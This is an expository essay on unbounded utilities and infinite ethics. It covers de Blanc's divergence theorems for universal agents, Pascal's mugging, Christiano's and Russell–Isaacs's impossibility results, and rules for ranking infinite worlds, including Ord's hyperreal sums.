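The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that no agent of this kind can have a finite expected value if its utility is unbounded and computable. In the first of two papers, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

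- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with its results so far.
- Each of these functions has a probability above zero. Some computable function also gives a positive lower bound on that probability, based on the position of the hypothesis in a list of all programs. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility depends on the number that the environment returns. It is unbounded, and its absolute value never drops below some computable function that is itself unbounded.

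The proof uses a function B, which is related to the "Busy Beaver" numbers in the theory of computation. For each position *x* in the list of programs, B(x) is the largest number that any program up to that position returns on the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. No program can calculate B, and for every computable function, B exceeds that function at infinitely many positions.

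De Blanc then converts each program into a hypothesis about the environment that repeats the known results on the inputs the agent has tried. On the new input, the hypothesis runs the program and returns a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. Because this conversion is mechanical, the lower bounds on the probabilities of these hypotheses fall at a computable rate. Their utilities grow like B, which overtakes every computable rate infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the series cannot converge. Bounded utility always gives a finite expectation, so under these assumptions a computable utility function has convergent expected values if and only if it is bounded.

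*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent like AIXI, which acts and receives a perception at every step, forever. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc requires it to be "computably unbounded from above", which means that for any level, a program can find an opening stretch of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that level. An example is a utility equal to the number of 1s that the agent perceives before the first 0. This number has no upper limit, and a program can compute it once the 0 arrives. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

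More evidence does not help the agent. The environments in the proof reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, so those observations cannot make them less probable. The agent's actions also have no effect in these environments, so the same enormous terms appear in the sum for every policy. Subtracting one policy's sum from another's to cancel those terms does not solve the problem in general, because a small change to the construction makes the enormous payoff depend on the agent's next action, and then the differences between policies fail to converge too.

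A prior that penalizes complicated hypotheses more heavily doesn't solve the problem either. In de Blanc's example, the program at position *i* in the list gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, so the weight halves with each program, whereas the universal prior halves it only with each extra bit of length. The theorem still applies because it covers any prior with a computable lower bound.

De Blanc's 2007 theorem assumes that the set of hypotheses contains every computable function that fits the data. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant tried to refute the theorem by choosing a smaller set for which the sum converges. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the smaller set doesn't meet its assumption.

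De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the problem, including using a smaller set of hypotheses, which might be enough, and bounding the utility function, which is perhaps the simplest. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility has no upper limit but its expectation is finite, because program *i* needs only about log₂ i bits to specify, while its weight in de Blanc's example falls like 2⁻ⁱ.

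The last option is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that it depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. An aggregative goal concerns the world itself, so the 2009 theorem does not directly cover it, but the same problem probably arises. If each hypothesis is a program that outputs a complete description of a world, and another program can count the happy lives in it, the 2007 argument works with worlds in place of numbers.

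*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI for general utility functions and requires them to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to total utility. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, continuity also makes the utility function bounded, so de Blanc's theorems do not apply.

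A bound on expected value would not by itself guarantee a best policy. For example, an agent might get 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. No policy's expected value exceeds 1, but the agent always does better by waiting one more step, and if it waits forever it gets nothing.

### Pascal's mugging

The same growth can mislead an agent that considers only one large payoff. In a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward for it. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

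Suppose the wallet is worth 5 units, and let p(N) be the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver N units. The agent can refuse every offer only if p(N) × N stays below 5 for all N, which requires its credence to fall at least as fast as 1/N. Suppose its credence in a promise of 10¹⁰ units is 10⁻³⁰. The offer has an expected value of 10⁻²⁰ units, so the agent refuses. The mugger then promises 10¹⁰⁰ units. The agent finds this a million times less believable, so its credence drops to 10⁻³⁶, but the offer's expected value rises to 10⁶⁴ units. A penalty that grew with the size of the claim could block this, but the universal prior has no such penalty.

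Every expected value in this example is finite, so the agent can compare its options, and it concludes that it should hand over the wallet. The sum diverges only once the agent includes all the larger promises that someone might make.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that people who try to do as much good as possible face real choices of this kind. Bostrom has estimated that civilisation descended from ours could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If we give that figure a credence of only 1 percent, an act with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing such a future is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation, so it would take priority over almost any ordinary good a person could do. Tarsney's intuition is that taking such a long shot is permissible but not required, whereas maximising expected value requires it.

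### Christiano's impossibility result

We might blame all this on the numbers and hope that a better way of calculating expectations will fix it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano shows that the conflict arises even for an agent that calculates nothing and merely prefers some lotteries to others. In *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022), no preference relation over all lotteries can have these three properties:

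- Under *antisymmetry*, the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Under *unbounded utilities*, there is an endless list of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each outcome after X₁ is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. More exactly, the agent prefers an even chance of X₀ or X₁ to X₀ for certain, and it prefers an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome on the list to each later outcome for certain.
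- Under *dominance*, if the agent replaces every prize in a lottery with something it prefers, it prefers the new lottery. This holds even if the lottery has infinitely many prizes.

Outcomes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would satisfy the second condition, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 9 is more than 3. Now take a lottery L with a ½ chance of X₀, a ¼ chance of X₁, a ⅛ chance of X₂ and so on:

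L = ½ X₀ + ¼ X₁ + ⅛ X₂ + 1/16 X₃ + …

We replace each prize with the even gamble that the agent prefers to it:

½ (½ X₀ + ½ X₁) + ¼ (½ X₀ + ½ X₂) + ⅛ (½ X₀ + ½ X₃) + …

By dominance, the agent prefers this new lottery to L. But when we add up the chances, X₀ has ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ has ¼, X₂ has ⅛ and so on, so the new lottery is L. The agent therefore prefers L to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

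One commenter objected that the proof rearranges an infinite series, which can produce nonsense when the series doesn't converge. That happens in the Pasadena game, but the terms rearranged here are probabilities, which are all positive and sum to 1, so their order doesn't matter. The proof never adds up values or assumes that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, so adopting a richer number system doesn't avoid the result.

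If the agent's values are unbounded in both directions, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Take a lottery over outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss that follows it, every pair is worse than getting nothing (the first comes to ½ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = −¼). If we leave the first gain on its own and pair each loss with the gain that follows it, every part is better than getting nothing. By this form of dominance, the same lottery is then both worse and better than getting nothing.

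### Better than itself

Russell and Isaacs derive a similar contradiction directly from the St Petersburg gamble. A ticket for the gamble is better than any prize it could win. Suppose we replace each prize with an unplayed ticket. If improving every prize improves the gamble, the modified gamble is better than the original. But the player of the modified gamble always ends up with an ordinary St Petersburg ticket, so the ticket is better than itself.

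This argument relies on *Countable Independence*, which extends the independence axiom of expected utility theory to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. A closely related principle, the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, applies to a list of things the agent might learn that covers all the possibilities. If one option is at least as good as another in every case on the list, and better in some, then it is better overall, even if the list is infinite.

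To show why violating these principles is a problem, Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money linearly and holds a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers to swap it for another ticket, played with a different coin, and add $100. The journey costs $50, so Lin sets off. At the stranger's door she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own, still unplayed, is worth more than $116 to her, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, because any payout would be finite. By following her preferences at each step, she ends up worse off than if she had stayed at home. In a variation, she would pay to avoid learning a ticket's result.

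These are standard objections to people who violate the ordinary independence axiom. Russell and Isaacs argue that the objections are just as strong when a question has infinitely many possible answers. They also prove that an agent avoids these problems exactly when its preferences satisfy the ordinary axioms and *Limitedness*, which rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before.

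Limitedness is weaker than a bound on utility, because it still allows some things to be infinitely better than others. In one example, Maggie finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. More generally, an agent with coherent preferences can give each outcome a list of numbers between −1 and 1, in order of priority, and compare expectations from the top of the list down. But it can't have an endless series of kinds of good, each infinitely better than the last.

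An agent like Maggie could still choose act C in the test case. It could consistently rank an infinite good first and ordinary welfare second, but this would be fanatical, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of the infinite good would then determine its choice.

### When the parts and the total disagree

Unbounded values also cause a conflict within aggregative ethics. Suppose an agent must choose how many happy people will live on two planets. S is the result of a St Petersburg game, which is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on. Under the first plan, each planet gets S people. Under the second, a coin toss decides which planet gets 2S people, and the other gets 2.

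Each planet on its own has the same prospects under both plans: a ½ chance of 2 people, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. An agent that judged the plans planet by planet would therefore be indifferent between them. But the second plan has two more happy people in every possible case, with a total of 2S + 2 rather than 2S.

In 2021 the philosopher Zachary Goodsell proved that three principles are inconsistent, given the mild assumption that adding two equally well-off people to some equally well-off population makes it better or worse. *Stochastic dominance* is the principle that one act is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. *Impartiality* means that the value of a finite world depends only on how many people have each level of welfare. *Anteriority* means that two acts are equally good if every possible person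 has the same chance of existing, and the same chances of each level of welfare, under both.

Jeffrey Russell proved in 2023 that stochastic dominance and impartiality also conflict with *separability*, the principle that the ranking of acts doesn't depend on parts of the world the acts don't affect. Philosophers have used principles like anteriority and separability to argue for utilitarianism. These theorems weaken such arguments, because a total view that accepts unbounded gambles can't keep all of the principles. The theorems also count against many other impartial theories.

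Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use the theory of fair prices for bets to reach a related conclusion. They show that when payoffs are unbounded, there are general circumstances in which coherent preferences can't depend on probabilities and utilities alone.

### Which premise to give up

Christiano would give up unbounded utilities. This is the easiest way to avoid the contradictions, though he admits that people may simply have such preferences, in which case it isn't clear that anyone can reject them. There are also good arguments for unbounded utilities. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who points out that if a person's utility function is bounded, there must be some future date at which a thousand years of utter happiness is worth less to them than a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find this odd, and similar cases about saving large numbers of people trouble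 them even more. After defending their principles at length, they say they are not sure what to think.

Defenders of unbounded utility usually give up dominance and independence for lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory, and Ord notes that some theorists keep unbounded utility by ranking gambles without giving them numerical expected values. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* appeals to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's advice to look at the limiting process that produced an infinity when it causes trouble. Defenders still have to explain why the principles should hold only for lotteries with finitely many prizes, since the story about Lin supports the infinite versions in much the same way. One possible explanation is that Lin's misfortune depends on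 someone being able to report the result of a gamble with no upper limit, which no physical system could do in every case.

Another option is to keep unbounded utilities and restrict the agent's beliefs. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expectation to be finite. Christiano replies that under his own credences, the expected number of happy people already seems to diverge as the St Petersburg sum does. De Blanc proved that an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded, computable utility function can't meet the commenter's condition, so its designers would have to change the prior.

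For anyone committed to utilities that are unbounded in both directions, the option Christiano finds most appealing is more drastic. They would stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and look for another way to describe preferences over uncertain situations, though he does not offer one. An AI designer who took this route would have to give up expected value altogether, even in ordinary choices where it works well.

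## Ranking infinite worlds by something finer than a total

If one immortal person enjoys 2 units of welfare every day and another enjoys 1, both lives have infinite total welfare. Yet the first life is better, because it has more welfare every day. Philosophers and economists have built on this observation to develop several rules for comparing infinite worlds. These rules change only how the agent adds up value, not its credences or what it values.

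### Comparing growing regions

Following Bostrom, we can write a world as a list of the values at its locations, here the days of an immortal life:

w₁: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …

w₂: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

w₃: 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

On any finite set of days, w₁ contains more value than w₂, so the simplest rule ranks it higher. That rule can't compare w₁ with w₃, because w₃ is better on the second day. In 1997, the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a stronger rule. It ranks one world above another if we can expand any finite set of locations to a larger finite set where the first world contains more value, and still does however many more locations we add, as long as the number is finite. World w₁ contains more value than w₃ on any finite set of three or more days, so this rule ranks it higher.

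The stronger rule still fails when each world is better at infinitely many locations:

w₄: 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …

w₅: 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

We can always put w₅ ahead by adding enough odd days, or w₄ by adding enough even ones. Vallentyne and Kagan's answer is to allow only unbroken regions. This requires locations with a natural order, which times and places arguably have and people don't. By the end of day 4, w₄ has provided 10 units and w₅ only 8, and w₄ stays ahead from then on. Economists use almost the same test for streams of welfare over time and call it the *overtaking criterion*. Stream x is better than stream y if, after some time T, the running total of x is always higher:

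x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ > y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ for every t > T

The regional version also works if there is no first day. If the patterns of w₄ and w₅ also extend forever into the past, every run of four or more days still contains more value under w₄'s pattern.

The regional rule fails for some worlds because of their shape. Bostrom describes a world made of two endless stretches, one with a beginning and the other with an end. Suppose one such world is better than another throughout the first stretch and worse at a single location in the second. It seems clearly better overall, but a region that starts at that location can grow forever without reaching the first stretch.

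The rule can also fail in more ordinary choices. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, adds up value in ever larger spheres of space and time, and counts a world as better only if its total eventually becomes and stays higher, wherever the spheres are centred. In one example, a family that will celebrate Christmas forever moves to a new house. If the spheres are centred nearer the old house, they reach each year's lost celebration there just before the one at the new house, so the difference in the totals alternates between −1 and 0. The rule can't even establish that the move makes no difference, and the same holds if the family moves only a millimetre.

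Chaotic effects cause a more serious problem. If you help someone across a road, you delay a few drivers, which changes which children are conceived that evening, and the differences spread indefinitely. Suppose the later changes are independent of one another and as likely to be good as bad. The difference between the two worlds' running totals is then a random walk, so with probability one it keeps returning to zero and neither world stays ahead permanently, however many lives the original act saved.

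Wilkinson's repair accounts for the size and duration of each lead by measuring the area between the two running totals as the spheres grow. A world ranks higher if its net area grows to infinity. If the area stays within fixed limits, the worlds are equal, which is the right result for the family's move. Wilkinson argues that this also settles the chaotic case, because the chance of the area staying within any fixed limits falls to zero. But the area can exceed any fixed limits without settling on one side. Under a symmetric random walk, it keeps swinging between large positive and large negative values, so the amended rule still does not rank the worlds.

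### Why a ranking of worlds is not enough

An agent rarely knows which world an act will bring about. Bostrom gives an example with two growing worlds:

w₆: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, …

w₇: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, …

The regional rule ranks w₆ above w₇, and w₇ above w₂ (1, 1, 1, …). Suppose one act will certainly bring about w₇, and another will bring about w₆ with probability p and w₂ otherwise. To choose between them, the agent has to know how large p must be for the gamble to be worth taking. The ranking can't provide this, because it doesn't show how much better one world is than another.

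John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which justifies maximising expected value, derives these amounts from a person's preferences between gambles. Bostrom points out that this doesn't help here, because an aggregative goal must itself determine which gambles are better, so we can't start from a ranking of gambles.

One proposal is to calculate the expected value at each location separately. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, attributes it to Bostrom, Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham. An even chance of 2, 2, 2, … or 0, 0, 0, … has an expected value of 1 at every location, so it beats a guaranteed 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The method also handles unpredictable effects, since a change that is as likely to be good as bad has an expected value of zero.

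Wilkinson shows that the method can recommend an act that is certain to make the world worse. A new energy source would bring a limited period of benefits, followed by pollution that harms people forever. The longer it takes to get working, the longer the benefits last:

Probability ½: 2, −½, −½, −¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, …

Probability ¼: 0, 2, 2, −¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, …

Probability ⅛: 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, …

The list continues in the same way. No matter when the benefits end, the remaining losses come in blocks that each add up to −1, so the total is always minus infinity. But the expected value at every location is positive (1, ¼, ¼, 1/16 and so on). The method therefore ranks using the energy source above doing without it, even though every possible outcome of using it is worse.

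Wilkinson proposes taking expectations of differences instead. The agent picks one possible world as a baseline, describes every other world by the sum of its differences from that baseline, and compares the expected sums. The energy source then has an expectation of minus infinity, compared with 0 for the alternative, so the agent rejects it.

When the differences are infinite, a second version compares the gaps between successive worlds. For example, a gamble might give an even chance of 3, 3, 3, … or 0, 0, 0, …, while the alternative is a certain 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The gap from the middle world up to the best is 2, 3, 2, 3, …, and the gap from the worst up to the middle is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first gap is more than twice the second, so the gamble is better. The agent needs only rough limits on the gap sizes, not a total for each world.

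### Value per unit of space and time

The simplest way to give an infinite world a number is to use its average. Bostrom defines *value density* by drawing a sphere in space and time, subtracting the bad inside it from the good, dividing by the sphere's size, and letting the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number wherever the sphere is centered, that number is the world's value density. The density is 2.5 for the pattern in w₄ and 2 for the pattern in w₅. An agent can multiply these numbers by probabilities in the usual way.

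Like average utilitarianism, however, this measure is unaffected by finite improvements to an infinite world, so all acts with finite effects tie again. Worlds like w₆, whose values keep growing, have no density. Size also matters under an aggregative goal, since a big happy world is better than a small one with the same average. Bostrom says that respecting this would require ranking every infinite world with a positive density above every finite world, which leads back to fanaticism.

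Ord compares the two kinds of failure to photography. The ordinary total is like an overexposed picture in which everything infinite is pure white. Averaging is like adding a dark filter, which reveals differences between infinite worlds but hides finite differences. Showing both kinds of difference requires a number system with a wider range.

### Totals that keep track of finite changes

Hyperreal numbers include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. We can write each one as an endless list of ordinary numbers, with 5 as (5, 5, 5, …), and add or multiply two lists entry by entry. The number ω is the list (1, 2, 3, 4, …). It is larger than every ordinary number, because its entries eventually pass any finite value. ω + 1 is the list (2, 3, 4, 5, …), which is larger than ω by exactly 1. The reciprocal 1/ω is (1, ½, ⅓, …), an infinitesimal, which means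 it is above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. The elementary laws of arithmetic still hold.

Expected values are straightforward to calculate if the outcomes already have infinite numbers as their values. Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, a still larger system that John Conway built by repeatedly filling the gaps between earlier numbers. In this system, the coin toss that brings infinite value on heads and 10,000 units on tails is worth ½ω + 5,000, so it no longer ties with the one that brings nothing on tails. Chen and Rubio also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for a finite set of lotteries that allows surreal probabilities. But as Bostrom points out, an aggregative goal also needs a rule for getting from the contents of a world to its number.

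We might try reading the world's list of values directly as a hyperreal number. This fails because two lists that differ in only finitely many places stand for the same number, so w₂ and w₃ would have the same value. Bostrom instead uses the list of running totals:

w₂: (1, 2, 3, 4, …) = ω

w₁: (2, 4, 6, 8, …) = 2ω

w₃: (1, 4, 5, 6, …) = ω + 2

Ord, who suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004, turned it into a general theory of infinite sums in 2025. The economist Marcus Pivato had explored the same idea in a 2008 working paper. Ord's theory replaces the usual sum "to infinity" with a sum up to ω:

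f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … = the number with the list (f(1), f(1) + f(2), f(1) + f(2) + f(3), …)

Formulas for finite sums then carry over, with ω as the number of terms:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω

2 + 2 + 2 + … = 2ω

0 + 1 + 1 + … = ω − 1

1 + 2 + 3 + … = ω(ω + 1)/2

1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^ω − 1

If a sum has an ordinary finite answer, the new method gives the same answer or one infinitesimally close to it. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … comes to 1 − 1/2^ω, which we can round to 1. Ord treats integrals the same way, so the area under the curve 1/x from 1 onwards is the natural logarithm of ω.

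These numbers can be used in expected-value calculations. Suppose one act certainly brings about w₃, worth ω + 2. Another brings about w₂ with probability p, and otherwise a world worth ω + 3. The second act's expected value is ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better exactly when p is below ⅓. The same method applies to the question about w₆ and w₇. Their totals both grow roughly like ω²/2, while w₂ is worth only ω, so the gamble on w₆ is better than a certain w₇ only if p is 1 or infinitesimally close to it.

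A reader of Ord's post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why anyone should calculate such expectations. The usual justification relies on the continuity axiom, which infinite values violate. Ord replied that the axiom is plainly false in these cases, but he expected that another justification could be found. Chen and Rubio's theorem provides one for finite sets of lotteries, using a version of the axiom that allows infinitesimal probabilities.

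### When the answer depends on an ultrafilter

Two lists stand for the same hyperreal number if they agree at "almost all" positions. This is clear enough when they differ at finitely many positions, but not when they agree at every odd position and differ at every even one. An *ultrafilter* settles such cases by specifying which sets of positions count as large. The kind used here follows these rules:

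- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- For any set of positions, either the set or its complement (all the other positions) is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large, and the positions that two large sets share also form a large set.

Many ultrafilters satisfy these rules, but nobody can fully specify one. The proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

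The choice of ultrafilter matters for a sum such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the set of odd positions is large, and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is large. The same world would therefore be infinitely good under one ultrafilter and infinitely bad under another.

Ord considers treating such sums as undefined, or choosing one ultrafilter and accepting its answers, but prefers to count a claim as settled only if it holds on every ultrafilter. By that standard, we can say that this sum is infinite, but not whether it is positive. Adding 7 to one of its terms still raises it by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter. An agent in a canonically infinite world could therefore know that an act makes the world better without knowing whether the world is good or bad.

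Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If the odd positions count as large under half of them, the sum above averages ¼, the same value that several older methods for such sums give. But nobody has yet defined the average properly.

If the agent accepts only comparisons that hold on every ultrafilter, Ord's method ranks welfare streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does. The method then adds only the numbers the agent needs to calculate differences and expectations. Committing to a single ultrafilter would also rank the remaining pairs, but arbitrarily. In an example from Bostrom, the running totals of the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … cycle through 1, −1 and 0, so the choice of ultrafilter determines whether that world is better than, worse than or equal to a world of zeros.

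Reactions in 2026 have differed on how much this matters. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, the blogger Elias Schmied found Ord's approach convincing enough to stop seeing infinite ethics as a threat to utilitarianism. Schmied considers the dependence on ultrafilters tolerable, partly because our intuitions about such examples are unclear too. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says the method solves some problems and creates new ones, since nothing determines which ultrafilter to use.

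A reader of Schmied's post gave a sharper objection, which starts from two worlds:

1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …

−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …

Both running totals are 0 at every even position, so if the even positions are large, both worlds are worth 0. Adding one neutral moment, a 0, to the start of each list moves the zeros in the running totals to the odd positions. The worlds are now worth ω/2 and −ω/2, so the tie has become an infinite difference. If the odd positions are large, the added 0 instead turns an infinite difference into a tie. An agent that requires agreement among all ultrafilters avoids this reversal, but it can't say whether the first world is strictly better, with or without the added 0.

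### A price for the St Petersburg gamble

Ord's method also gives a value to the St Petersburg gamble. Ord goes through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, multiplying each by its probability. Only the powers of two contribute:

0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + … = ⌊log₂ ω⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. This number is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so any positive real probability of a prize worth ω beats the gamble.

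The result depends on the order of addition. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. Adding by payoff has the awkward consequence that doubling every prize slightly less than doubles the total. Each contribution doubles but comes later in the sum, so the new total is 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2. Ord suggests that arranging the cases from worst to best and integrating over their probabilities might solve this.

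Any infinite value for the gamble conflicts with a version of the *sure-thing principle*, which says a gamble should never be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. But as Russell and Isaacs argued, any finite value is too low.

We could avoid the conflict by denying that any guaranteed outcome has such a small infinite value. The gamble would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one. Ord rejects this because such values arise naturally. A life with good days only on square-numbered days (1, 4, 9 and so on) is worth ⌊√ω⌋. Dyson's endless life, with ever longer periods of hibernation, might be worth only about log ω. Ord's best guess is that we should give up this form of the sure-thing principle in infinite cases. The agent would still be open to losses like Lin's wasted $50 journey to swap tickets.

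### Where the sum begins

Unlike a life, which has a first day, physical space has no obvious point from which to start adding up value. To evaluate an infinite space, Ord adds up the value in a growing sphere. If each unit of volume contains value ρ, the total is (4/3)πρω³. But the answer can depend on where the sphere is centred. In Bostrom's example, the values along a line run …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If we start at −1 and expand in both directions, the running totals are −1, −3, −5, …, which gives −2ω + 1. If we start at 1, they are 1, 3, 5, …, which gives 2ω − 1. Centring the sum on the agent would fix the starting point, but Schmied calls this unprincipled, and it could make two agents with the same goal disagree about which world is better.

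Moving events in time also changes the total. If we add a neutral day before 1, 2, 3, …, we get 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less. Ord regards this as unavoidable, because subtracting 1 from every day of the original list gives the same result, and making every day worse has to count as a loss.

Another problem arises when infinite values combine. A world with ω units at every moment should apparently be worth ω × ω = ω². But ω² is already the value of a world with 1, 3, 5, 7, … units at successive moments, which is worse at every moment. Ord considers this unresolved and suggests that using a region that grows in all dimensions at once may help.

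Relativity raises a further difficulty, because how far away an event is in time depends on the observer. Wilkinson (2020) shows that the most promising rankings of infinite worlds then depend on the observer too. Wilkinson considers this absurd, and argues that modifying the rankings to fit the physics can overcome it.

### Respecting improvements or ignoring positions

All of these rules take the arrangement of value into account, which an impartial goal was supposed to ignore. Bostrom illustrates the conflict with Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each. Happy guests count for 1 and the others for 0. Here are two arrangements:

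1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

If rooms are the locations, growing regions, value density and hyperreal totals all rank the first arrangement higher. But both arrangements contain infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many others, so the guests can move between them by swapping rooms. Nobody arrives, leaves or feels any different. By these rankings, switching to the first arrangement would improve the world even though no one would be better off.

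Two principles conflict here. *Pareto* requires that if one world is at least as good as another at every location and better at some, it is better overall. *Anonymity* requires that rearranging the values among the locations makes no difference. A short example shows that no ranking can satisfy both without restriction:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

The first world is at least as good at every location and better at infinitely many, so by Pareto it is better. But the second is a rearrangement of the first, so by anonymity they are equal. Ord chooses Pareto and keeps only *finite anonymity*, which covers rearrangements of finitely many values. We can also allow some infinite rearrangements. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) cites a proof that Pareto is compatible with a group of rearrangements exactly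 when repeating any one of them returns each value to its starting place after finitely many steps. Swapping the guest in each odd-numbered room with the guest in the next room meets this condition, even though it moves infinitely many guests.

Wilkinson argues that finite anonymity is all the impartiality we need. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter which people benefit as long as the same number do, but there are several ways to compare the sizes of infinite groups. In the last example, the two groups of happy locations are equally large if we match them one to one. But the first group contains the second and is denser, so it is larger by either of those measures. Schmied similarly traces the drawbacks of Ord's method to a single cause, which is giving up one-to-one matching as the measure of size. On this view, escaping paralysis requires accepting some sensitivity to order and to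 the starting point.

In 1980, the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. But *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) explains that no function assigning ordinary numbers to worlds can represent such a ranking. William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that its existence can't be proved from the axiom of dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that is enough for almost all of economics. Zame concluded that nobody could explicitly describe such a ranking. Designers who want to write down a rule that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity must therefore accept that it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked.

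Recent work refines these results without overturning them. Greinecker and Nielsen show that a ranking can satisfy both principles and have almost no ties, which refutes Zame's further claim that such rankings must fail to strictly compare most pairs of worlds. Fatalini and Serafin prove that such a ranking can exist even in a version of set theory that lacks the ultrafilters Ord's method requires. Completing the ranking therefore requires a weaker assumption than the existence of those ultrafilters, but it still requires some form of the axiom of choice.

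Weakening Pareto lets ordinary numbers rank infinite worlds in some cases. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) cites a result about a version of Pareto that applies only when all but a vanishing share of generations gain. A numerical function can satisfy both this version and anonymity exactly when the number of possible welfare levels is finite. This wouldn't help an agent choose between acts that affect only finitely many lives, because the weakened principle doesn't apply to such choices.

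### Places or persons

The Pareto principle can rank worlds differently depending on whether we compare them place by place or person by person. Wilkinson describes an infinite line of dancers and a choice of two dances. Each dancer enjoys both dances equally, but in the second the happy dancers stand further apart. The first dance is better if we compare places in the line, but the two are equally good if we compare dancers.

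The philosopher Amanda Askell, whom Wilkinson quotes, favours comparing worlds by people rather than by places: "Ethics is concerned with people." Comparing by places can lead to strange results. In Hilbert's hotel, suppose every guest in the second arrangement loses 0.1 units, and the guests then swap rooms to form the first arrangement. Each group of three rooms now contains 1.7 units instead of 1, so a comparison by rooms favours the change, although every guest is worse off.

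Wilkinson replies that comparing outcomes person by person leaves far too many choices undecided. Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line, and the agent must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Letting every fifth person die seems clearly better, but we can't rank the two outcomes if we apply Pareto to people and assume that the ranking doesn't depend on which particular people are involved.

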